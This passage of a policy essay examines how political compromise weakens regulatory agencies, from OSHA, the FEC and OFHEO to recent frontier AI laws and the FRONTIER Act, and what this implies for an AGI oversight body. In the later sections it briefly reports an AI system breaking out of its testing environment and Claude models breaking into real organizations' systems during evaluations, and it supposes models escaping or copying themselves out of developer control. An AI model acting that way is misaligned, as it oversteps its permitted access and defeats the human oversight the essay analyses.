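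The FEC also shows the limits of one fix for OSHA's Review Commission, letting members stay until their successors arrive. FEC members already have that right, and Ellen Weintraub was still serving in 2023 on a term that had ended in 2007. But the right does not help when members resign, which is how the FEC lost its quorum in 2019 and again in 2020, or when the president removes them. President Trump removed Weintraub in early 2025. The FEC lost its quorum that spring, but would have kept it with her as the fourth member.

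### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a regulator on a yearly allowance

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are federally chartered, shareholder-owned companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Investors assumed the government would rescue them in a crisis, which let the companies borrow cheaply and take large risks. In 1992 Congress set up the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to oversee their finances. The two companies were the main opponents of a strong regulator, and they had many supporters in Congress because they made home loans cheaper.

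Congress put OFHEO inside the federal housing department, which kept the job of setting the companies' housing goals. It also wrote low capital requirements into the statute. Capital is the cushion of shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The companies needed capital worth 2.5% of the assets on their books and 0.45% of most of the mortgages they only guaranteed. A company with $1 trillion in mortgages on its books and $2 trillion in guarantees therefore had to hold

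0.025 × $1 trillion + 0.0045 × $2 trillion = $34 billion.

That is about 1.1% of the $3 trillion at risk. A bank that held ordinary home loans needed about 4%. OFHEO could also require capital based on a simulated ten-year crisis, but Congress specified much of the simulation in the law, and the office did not finish the rule until 2001.

OFHEO's budget gave the companies another way to resist. Their fees funded the office, but it could not spend the money until Congress approved the amount each year. Bank regulators, by contrast, set and spend their own fees. OFHEO had fewer than 200 employees for its first decade, and by 2003 the companies it supervised had about $1.8 trillion in assets. According to OFHEO's 2006 report on Fannie Mae's accounting, the company's lobbyists tried to obstruct the office's investigation by getting Congress to withhold part of its funding until its director left.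 OFHEO was describing an adversary, but Fannie Mae did agree to pay $400 million to settle the accounting case.

Congress replaced OFHEO in July 2008 with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which controls its own fees and can set higher capital requirements. By then the housing market was collapsing. In September the new agency took control of both companies, which eventually needed about $190 billion from the Treasury. They were still under its control in 2025.

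The yearly appropriation helps explain why OFHEO was slow to challenge the companies' accounting, but it explains their collapse less well. The Office of Thrift Supervision had its own fee income and still did not prevent the 2008 failures of Washington Mutual and IndyMac, two large mortgage lenders. The low capital requirements probably did more damage, because even an aggressive OFHEO would have had trouble demanding much more capital than the statute required.

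### The labor board: opponents split an agency that already existed

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) protects workers' right to organize. Congress set it up in 1935 as a unitary agency to handle complaints against employers. Employers thought it was biased toward unions. The American Federation of Labor was also unhappy, because it believed the board favored a rival group of unions.

In 1947 the House voted to replace the board with two separate bodies, one to prosecute and one to judge. The Senate would not split the agency, and the final law, the Taft-Hartley Act, kept it whole but gave it a second head. As Mintz describes, the president separately appoints a General Counsel, who alone decides whether to issue a complaint and prosecutes the case, while the board judges it. President Truman vetoed the law, and Congress overrode the veto.

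The labor board makes most of its policy by deciding cases, so the split left policy with the judges, whereas at OSHA the prosecuting side also writes the rules. Robert Denham, the labor board's first General Counsel, fought publicly with the board, and Truman forced him out in 1950. Relations later improved, partly because the statute made it fairly clear that the board has the final say on policy within the agency.

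The split did give the General Counsel great power to block cases. Neither the board nor a court can normally order the General Counsel to issue a complaint, so a worker fired for organizing may never get a hearing. Presidents Biden and Trump each fired the General Counsel they inherited soon after taking office, in 2021 and 2025, so control of prosecutions can now change almost as soon as the president does.

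The board's fixed terms have not kept presidents from influencing it either. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) cites a finding that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the board through appointments. In January 2025 President Trump fired board member Gwynne Wilcox, which left the board without a quorum until the Senate confirmed new members that December.

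The board's best-known weaknesses are hard to blame on the 1947 split. The board cannot fine an employer for illegally firing a union supporter, and it must ask a court of appeals to enforce its orders. Both limits date from the 1935 law, which the unions' allies wrote.

### The Environmental Protection Agency as a harder case

Moe also uses the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as an example, but it fits his theory less easily. Nixon assembled it in 1970 from parts of other departments. The agency has a single head, and it writes rules, inspects polluters and judges many penalty cases through its own officials. Two days after signing the OSH Act, Nixon signed a Clean Air Act that gave the EPA strict deadlines and let citizens sue when it missed them.

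In Moe's view, the result matches "no one's idea of what an effective bureaucracy ought to look like." Yet combined US emissions of six common air pollutants have fallen by more than 70% since 1970, while the economy has grown several times over. Cleaner technology and the decline of heavy industry explain part of this, but few people doubt that the EPA's rules explain much of it. Moe's theory can partly explain the agency's strength. The Senate had passed its version of the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to 0, so environmentalists did not need to make concessions to win votes from people who wanted the law to fail. If Moe's supporters instead call the EPA crippled because it falls short of an ideal design, they will have trouble naming any agency that would be evidence against the theory.

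### When the opponents are other departments

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that Moe's starting point, interest groups, does not work for national security. Her 1999 book *Flawed by Design* examines the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council, all of which Congress wrote into law in 1947. Few private groups cared how the government organized its spies, and those that did had little information. Legislators could win few votes by mastering the subject. Officials in existing departments had the most at stake, because they stood to lose money, staff and authority to any new agency.

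The War Department wanted a unified military under one chief. The Navy feared losing its aircraft and the Marine Corps, and fought the plan for years. The compromise made the Joint Chiefs a committee in which each service's head could protect his own service. It had no chairman at first, and the law limited its staff to 100 officers. Congress did not give the chairman clear authority as the president's main military adviser until 1986.

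The CIA began with similar handicaps. The military services, the State Department and the FBI all wanted to keep their own intelligence work, so the law let them continue it and gave the CIA the job of coordinating them but no control over their budgets. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators still found that the agencies had failed to share what they knew. Congress created a Director of National Intelligence in 2004 to address this problem, which the departments had helped build into the original system.

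The National Security Council is the exception among Zegart's cases. It also came out of the Navy's bargaining but became useful because it sits inside the White House, where presidents could reshape its staff without asking Congress. A poor design does less lasting harm if someone who wants the agency to work can change it alone.

Zegart's argument is compatible with the rest of Moe's theory, because a threatened department wants much the same things as a threatened industry and may have better access to the people drafting the law. Such rivalries also occur outside national security. HEW's wish to protect its own health research helped to separate OSHA from its scientists, with little pressure from employers.

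### What the statistical studies measure

Individual histories can show how a clause works, but not how often such clauses weaken agencies. Lewis used 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 to test a related claim, that structure protects a policy from later politicians. If it does, agencies shielded from the president should last longer. He recorded which protections each agency had, such as fixed terms for its leaders, limits on how many of them could belong to one party, and exemption from the usual White House budget review. He then estimated how each protection changed an agency's life span, holding the others constant.

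Agencies were less permanent than their reputation suggests. By the end of 1997, 250 of the 423 had ended or gone through a major reorganization, and the median life was ten years. Protected agencies lasted longer. An agency that avoided the usual budget review had close to a 60% chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 20% for others. Party limits more than doubled the chance of lasting that long. Fixed terms appeared to raise it only from about 25% to 35%, and the estimate was too imprecise to be sure of any effect. Electing a president from a different party raised an agency's yearly risk of termination by about 65%.

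In Lewis's model, a protection with coefficient b multiplies an agency's typical life by e^b. The FEC has four of them: a statute created it (0.49), it avoids the usual budget review (1.41), its members have fixed terms (0.43), and the law limits each party's seats (1.16). Being a commission shortens its expected life (−0.69). The coefficients add up to 2.80, and e^2.80 is about 16, so in the model an agency with this combination typically lasts about 16 times as long as one with none of these features. This is a long extrapolation, since only 23 agencies in the data had party limits. Still, the FEC shows that an agency can be durable without being strong, since it has survived for half a century but has been unable to vote for the last 19 months.

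Lewis's results support Moe on political uncertainty more than on sabotage. They show that supporters benefit from insulating an agency, but not whether opponents made the agency worse at its job. Lewis also had no direct measure of the policies that agencies produced, so he assumed that protected agencies stay closer to what Congress wants. He could not distinguish agencies that opponents had closed from those that supporters had replaced with something better. The government closed four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, and all four count as terminations. OFHEO would have counted too if it had closed before the data ended.

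A person's view of insulation can also change over time. As a senator in the 1930s, Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways to keep transportation from becoming a "political football." As president, according to Lewis, he complained about the fragmented transportation policy he had helped create and came to favor a single department.

*Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design*, a 2004 article by B. Dan Wood and John Bohte, examines the initial design of about 140 agencies that Congress created over roughly a century. Wood and Bohte argue that the coalition behind a law chooses a structure that makes it hard for later politicians to change the agency's policy, and that it has more reason to do so when political conflict is high. The data generally fit this argument. Conflict between the president and Congress when an agency was created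 helped predict how far its design shielded it from political control.

This is useful evidence that politics shapes structure, because it does not depend on a few famous agencies. But general conflict between the president and Congress is only a rough measure of what happened on a particular bill. We would expect more conflict to produce more elaborate structures whether the agency's opponents demanded the protective features or its supporters wanted them as a defense.

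Christopher Carrigan came closer to measuring performance. After the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, governments reorganized regulators that critics thought had too many conflicting jobs. In *Structured to Fail?* (2012), Carrigan tested the critics' view using the White House budget office's ratings of how well federal programs met their goals. Regulators that also did other kinds of work performed worse than the rest.

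But Carrigan also found that splitting such agencies could make things worse, because the separated staffs might still need to coordinate. His main case is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue. After the Gulf spill, the Interior Department divided this work among three offices. But the revenue collectors had already worked largely apart from the safety regulators. Many of them were in Colorado, while offshore regulation was centered in Louisiana. Carrigan gives more weight to politicians' and voters' demand for more drilling than to the agency's structure, and reorganizing the agency could not change that demand.

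The ratings have their own problems, because the budget office worked for the president and an agency could look successful by choosing easy goals. Carrigan also asked whether competing tasks hurt an agency, not whether its opponents had imposed them.

| Study | What it explains | Does it record what opponents demanded? | Does it measure performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | How long agencies last | No | No |
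| Wood and Bohte | How much protection their design gives | Only general political conflict | No |
| Carrigan | How well they meet their goals | No | Yes, through White House ratings |

### The danger of picking cases by hindsight

OSHA, the CPSC, the FEC and OFHEO are popular examples partly because people already think they failed. A scholar who starts with a failed agency and searches its statute for a concession to opponents will nearly always find one, since few regulatory laws pass without concessions.

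Suppose 80 of 100 agencies have such a clause, and 30% of agencies fail whether they have one or not. Then 24 agencies with the clause fail, and six without it fail. A researcher who studies only the failures will find the clause in 80% of them and may conclude that it caused the trouble. But 56 of the 70 successful agencies have it too, which is also 80%. The clause has no effect in this example, but the researcher would have to study the successful agencies as well to see that.

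In a review, Pierce (2012) says that a book by Rena Steinzor and Sidney Shapiro gives a bleak account of five agencies that protect health and safety: the CPSC, the EPA, OSHA, the Food and Drug Administration and the federal car safety agency. Pierce also coauthored the treatise that blames OSHA's divided structure for much of its poor record. Yet of these five, only OSHA has a wholly separate commission to judge its cases, and only the CPSC has several members at its head. If all five did badly, something they share, such as small budgets or hostile presidents, is a more likely cause than the features that distinguish them.

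Comparing one agency before and after a change avoids some of this trouble, because its industry and most of its staff stay the same. The best example is the CPSC's faster rulemaking for infant products. At the FEC, by contrast, deadlocks multiplied while the voting rule stayed the same. But Congress usually changes an agency after a scandal, when it also gives it more money and attention, and an agency at its lowest point would probably have improved somewhat without the change.

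A better test would start with the laws instead of the agencies' reputations. Researchers could take every regulatory statute from a certain period and use the committee records to list what opponents asked for and what they got. People who had not seen the list would then rate each agency ten years later. The sample would have to include little-known agencies, because historians seldom write about regulators that do their jobs quietly.

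## What bargaining has done to frontier AI laws so far

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and Congress is considering one. These laws are so new that nobody yet knows which of their overseers will fail, so the cases can't be picked by hindsight. The drafts are mostly public, which lets us compare what sponsors first proposed with what survived. If Moe is right about political compromise, oversight should weaken between the first draft and the final text as sponsors trade away powers, money or penalties for votes. A change that strengthens the overseer counts against the theory.

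### California: the office SB 1047 would have created

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology. Developers of the largest models would have had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they met the bill's safety requirements. The division would have reviewed these certificates, published guidance and charged fees to cover its costs. The attorney general could have sued a developer over unsafe practices before those practices hurt anyone.

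In August 2024 an Assembly committee cut the division, with Wiener's agreement. The AI developer Anthropic had asked for this in a July letter that offered support if legislators amended the bill. It argued that state officials could easily be wrong about which precautions work in such a new field, and that the law should focus on holding developers accountable for harm. But an attorney general without a technical staff would also have had trouble judging a developer's safety plan. The amended bill kept some expert oversight through a nine-member board, housed in an existing agency, which would write rules for auditors and update the definition of a covered model.

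The same amendments weakened enforcement in three other ways. The attorney general could seek the bill's largest fines only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This limit followed from Anthropic's argument about uncertain precautions, but it meant that a reckless developer would not pay those fines if no harm had occurred or was imminent. The committee also dropped the perjury penalty, which startup founders feared could send them to prison for an honest mistake. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Reasonable care is more predictable because courts have long experience with it, but it is also easier to satisfy.

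Wiener's August concessions weakened the bill to satisfy some of its critics, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. None of the concessions dealt with that objection.

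Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which at first only protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster. After an expert panel convened by Newsom reported that June, Wiener added duties for developers, and Newsom signed the bill in September. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it gives no official the power to stop a model. These developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. An existing office costs less than a new one and can start sooner, but this one has little experience with AI.

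SB 53's fines are also much smaller, at most $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million. But the attorney general can seek SB 53's fine without showing any harm, for example when a developer breaks its own published safety plan. For everyday enforcement, that may make it more useful than a much larger fine that is available only after a disaster.

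Legislators weakened SB 53 before it passed by removing a requirement, in a July 2025 version, for yearly outside audits from 2030. One sincere reason to wait was that few firms knew how to audit a frontier model, though a 2030 start already gave them several years to learn. California has since begun to build an AI auditing profession. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws that month setting up state frameworks to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

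### New York: smaller fines and a new office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in June 2025. As passed, the bill barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it in 2026. The rewritten version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

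Hochul wanted New York's rules to match California's so that the leading technology states would have a common standard, which benefits companies that operate in both. The change also removed the original bill's strongest provision, a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from about 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%.

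The ban would have been hard to enforce, because the attorney general would have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable before anything had gone wrong. But without it, a developer can meet most of the law's requirements by publishing its plans and reporting its accidents.

The rewrite also strengthened the law by creating an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to oversee large frontier developers. The 2025 text had no dedicated overseer. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has opened registration for these developers, which will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. New York gave up large penalties but gained a permanent staff. This could be a good trade, since OSHA's inspectors have prevented injuries despite low fines, but only if the office has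 enough people and can look beyond the documents developers send it.

### Illinois: audits from 2028

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Otherwise, it resembles the California and New York laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

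Audits matter because the rest of this system depends on what developers choose to report about themselves. A developer might promise to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, then skip the test to meet a release date. An outside auditor with access to the developer's records could discover the skipped test, which would not show up in the published plan that officials read.

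Illinois adopted a requirement that California had dropped, which suggests that the industry cannot extract the same concessions in every state. One likely reason is that developers already had to write safety frameworks for California, so Illinois could demand more without imposing the full cost of a new system. The 2028 start also gives companies time to prepare for the requirement and to persuade Congress to override it.

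### Congress: the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a longer discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The Speaker referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

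The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess developers. A developer would need a licensed verifier if it had revenues above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time.

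If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. A catastrophic risk here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

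1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
3. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

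A developer that disobeyed an order could owe $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million for one violation that lasted the whole of a 90-day order. The Secretary acts first and the court reviews the decision afterwards, which reverses the sequence in the OSH Act.

The June draft had no such emergency power. The July bill also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary first published by the Canary Institute. Both changes strengthen oversight, and news of an AI incident may have helped bring them about. Cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, points out in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. But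 the sponsors had been revising the bill for seven weeks, so the incident cannot fully explain the changes.

The office that would carry out all this got weaker. The June draft gave the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing body at Commerce, authorized $100 million a year for three years, and allowed technical experts to be paid above the normal federal scale. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the July bill replaced these provisions with a single line in the definitions, which creates the Under Secretary and has the Secretary of Commerce appoint them. The bill authorizes no money or special hiring and allows only narrow fees. Yet the Under Secretary would have to finish three sets of rules within 180 days while finding staff and an office. OSHA has usually needed years to write a single standard, though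 most of its standards were harder to write.

The sponsors' announcement does not mention the missing money or give a reason for dropping it. The sponsors may have left the funding for later, since members often fill such gaps before a committee votes. If they do not, the bill would fit Moe's pattern of a grand promise assigned to an agency that cannot deliver it.

The July bill also omits the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that employees could still report an incident to the Under Secretary, but would risk their jobs. The omission may reflect committee jurisdiction rather than a deliberate concession, since the July bill updates only the parts of the June draft that concern the Commerce Department, as Capitol Releases reports, and employment law belongs to a different House committee. Either way, it weakens oversight, especially because the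 bill gives the Under Secretary no power to subpoena documents or investigate an accident. Smaller developers would not have to hire a verifier, so the government would depend largely on what those developers chose to report.

The proposals in Congress would also limit what states can do. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The July bill would override only state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but with no end date. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind it targets. The sponsors argue that developers need one national standard instead of fifty. That is reasonable if the national overseer works, but an unfunded office could leave Illinois without its audits and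 with little in return.

Advocates are divided on the result. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft and endorsed the July bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers themselves would still weigh a dangerous model's benefits against its risks when deciding whether to release it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wants to add requirements for containing models during testing, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

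The terms are still changing. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. The same day, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced a separate plan from three other House members.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

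Anthropic had meanwhile been showing congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. It sets a similar threshold for harm but gives the government less room to act. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

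| Question | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses developers? | Verifiers with a license from Commerce | Evaluators that register with Commerce but need no license |
| What can the government block? | Development, release or internal use | Release or use |
| Who decides first? | The Secretary of Commerce | A court, after the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
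| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides them in three areas | Congress overrides some of them |

Under the draft, developers may pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act also has developers hire their own verifiers, so the main difference is the license. An evaluator that depends on developers for income has a reason to be lenient, which the risk of losing its license helps to counter. Registration alone is cheaper and would let more evaluators into a young field, but it does less to correct that incentive.

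The need to convince a court first is the closest parallel to OSHA's bargain of 1970. It protects developers from hasty or political orders, but a short-term order with quick court review would remove most of that risk, as it would for OSHA's plant closures. If a model is already escaping its developer's control, even a few days of argument in court could matter.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had turned its published proposals into legislative language because policymakers asked for it, and that the draft left out some measures the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why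 Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that when people circulate a bill, others assume they want what is in it. The criticism is fair, because legislators have less reason to insist on anything stronger once they see a safety-minded company accept a court requirement. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that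 an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks has a point, since a rule that slows everyone down can protect whoever is ahead. But a company trying only to protect itself probably wouldn't ask for officials to be able to halt its own training runs, so the November outline is weaker evidence of self-interest than the October draft.

### Counting the changes

The table counts the changes to oversight in each bill. It leaves out Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline because they are opening offers. It also leaves out the FRONTIER Act's treatment of state laws, which became narrower but also permanent. For Illinois, it uses the earlier California and New York laws as the comparison, since the relevant change is from state to state.

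| Law or bill | Weaker oversight | Stronger oversight |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No Frontier Model Division; largest fines only after harm or an imminent threat; no perjury penalty; lower standard of care | None |
| SB 53 (enacted) | No outside audits | Safety frameworks and incident reports, backed by fines |
| RAISE Act (enacted) | No ban on unreasonably risky releases; fines cut by 90% | Dedicated office |
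| SB 315 (enacted) | None | Annual outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | No authorized money or special hiring; no whistleblower protection | Emergency orders; incident reports in 72 hours |

Nine changes weaken oversight and five strengthen it, which on the whole supports Moe's argument. At least six of the nine came after pressure from developers or from a governor whose signature the bill needed. It is less clear who wanted the other three.

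The changes are more evenly balanced in the laws that passed. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 together have three weakening and three strengthening changes. Four of the nine weakening changes were made to a bill that Newsom vetoed.

Simply counting the changes also gives them equal weight, although they differ in importance. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power probably matters more than its missing whistleblower clause, but an Under Secretary without staff would struggle to advise the Secretary on when to use that power.

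The enacted state laws also fit Moe's theory less well than the OSH Act does, because California and New York scaled back what they promised as well as the means of enforcement. The laws mainly require developers to publish plans, follow them and report accidents. This is closer to the modest law that the theory of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast predicts. Developers did get less regulation than the first sponsors wanted, in large part because the laws give the overseer less to do.

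## Whether an AGI oversight body would be weakened the same way

None of the state laws passed so far lets an official halt the training or release of a dangerous model. An AGI oversight body would need that power, and would also have to see inside laboratories, set tests, approve or block training and release, and punish developers who disobey. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control in similar terms, as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while that can still change the outcome. They observe that independent evaluators can now look and warn but cannot stop anything. Opponents could weaken a new body without defeating all five powers, because a body that can halt a model but cannot see inside the laboratory won't know when to halt it.

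### What opponents would ask for, power by power

Developers would probably offer to open their records only on notice, and only for an agreed list of documents, because the rest contains valuable trade secrets. OSHA lost some of its access in 1978, when the Supreme Court ruled that an inspector whom an employer turns away must get a warrant. An unguarded conveyor will still be there when the inspector returns, unless the employer has fixed it, which also serves the purpose of the inspection. Delay would be a bigger problem for an AGI oversight body, because a developer could delete a model's logs in minutes.

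An inspector with narrow access can also miss the problem entirely. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, an inspector who could read only 1,000 transcripts, chosen at random, would have about a 3% chance of finding even one.

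Opponents would probably want the body to adopt the industry's own tests, as Congress told OSHA in 1970 to adopt industry's consensus standards. That would give the body a rulebook at once, but companies could write tests that their models already pass. There is a fair argument for relying on developers, since they know their models best and the federal government has a severe shortage of staff with AI expertise, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes to uncompetitive pay. But if developers could also contest each new test as infeasible, the body might update its tests as slowly as OSHA issues standards, and tests designed for today's models would soon be of little use.

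A company can open a factory without OSHA's approval. Opponents of an AGI oversight body could get much the same result with a rule that approves a model automatically if the body misses a short deadline. If the deadline is 30 days and a proper test takes 45, the body must either block models on incomplete evidence, and risk a court overturning the decision, or let them through before testing is finished. Some deadline is reasonable, since an understaffed body could otherwise delay a company indefinitely.

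Developers will probably ask that the body have to go to a judge before it can order an emergency halt, as OSHA must when workers are in imminent danger. Anthropic's draft bill already contains a version of this requirement. If that fails, developers can ask that a halt order have no force while they contest it, a concession employers won on OSHA's repair orders.

Fines are easy to weaken because an amount that sounds large to voters may be small to a developer. OSHA's original fines were too low to deter much, and the $1 million cap on a first fine in California and New York may also be too low. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, or about $1 million a minute. The payments are spread over years, but a $1 million fine would still hardly affect a decision about when to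 release a model.

Developers have accepted reporting duties in three states and outside audits in one, so they will probably fight hardest over halts and large fines.

### How delay works when models change every few months

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a "pacing" problem, in which governance lags behind innovation because politics moves more slowly than laboratories do. A contested halt order could make this lag long. Suppose the law suspends the order while the developer contests it, the case takes 18 months, and the developer produces a new generation of models every six. Three generations would appear before the ruling. By then few people may still use the model in the case, though its successors may have the same fault.

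The 18 months are realistic by OSHA's standards, since the Review Commission's judges aim to finish conventional cases within 17 months, not counting any later review by the commissioners. The table shows how many new generations appear before a ruling if either number changes.

| Length of the case | New generation every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
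| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 months | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 36 months | 12 | 6 | 3 |

A tribunal's speed matters only relative to the pace of AI development. If AI systems speed up research so that a generation takes three months instead of six, a tribunal that cuts its cases from eighteen months to nine still takes three generations to decide each one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. Legislators could use those figures to see when a statutory deadline had become too slow.

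An order can become obsolete even sooner if it names a particular model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already update their models almost weekly, and argues that rules should apply to the company rather than the model. A halt order would have to cover a model's successors, or the developer could escape it with an update.

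If the order stands during the appeal, the developer releases none of those three generations before the ruling. But a developer that was right all along loses 18 months, and its rivals get three generations ahead. A short calculation compares the two rules. Let q be the chance that the order is justified, H the monthly harm from a dangerous model that keeps running, and C the monthly cost of halting a safe one. Over a case of D months, suspending the order costs qHD on average, and enforcing it costs (1 − q)CD. Enforcing it is better if

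qH > (1 − q)C.

The length of the case doesn't affect this comparison, because it assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. Even if only one order in five is justified, the orders should stand during the case as long as a dangerous model does more than four times as much harm in a month as a needless halt. Assuming steady harm understates the harm of suspending an order if a model could copy itself out of the developer's control on the first day.

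Shorter cases reduce the harm from a mistake whether the order is suspended or enforced while the case is pending. If the order is suspended, the developer benefits from every delay. If it is enforced, the developer wants a quick ruling but the agency may be in no hurry, so the law should set deadlines for both the agency and the tribunal.

### Reasons to expect another weak agency

A few companies have enormous sums at stake in AGI, while the benefit of preventing a disaster is spread across everyone. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that this kind of imbalance encourages regulatory capture. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that people qualified to regulate AI companies are often also qualified to work for them, and may share the companies' assumptions about which risks are serious. Companies may also find ways to reward officials who approve their systems, and the prize for being first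 to market could exceed anything the government can offer.

The political compromise Moe describes happens before an agency exists, but it can make this kind of capture easier later. If opponents keep special salaries out of the statute, the oversight body will have trouble hiring experts and will depend on developers to explain their own models.

The bill would also have to pass the same veto points as the OSH Act, in a Senate where most bills now need 60 votes.

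Some of the disputes would be sincere. A mistaken halt could cost a company billions of dollars. Because the evidence might include trade secrets or instructions for making a biological weapon, much of the hearing would have to be closed, and the public could not judge whether it was fair. A senator might want an independent tribunal for the reasons Javits gave in 1970. Opponents could then add a long suspension or a slow appeal to a proposal that sounds reasonable.

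### Reasons the bargain could go differently

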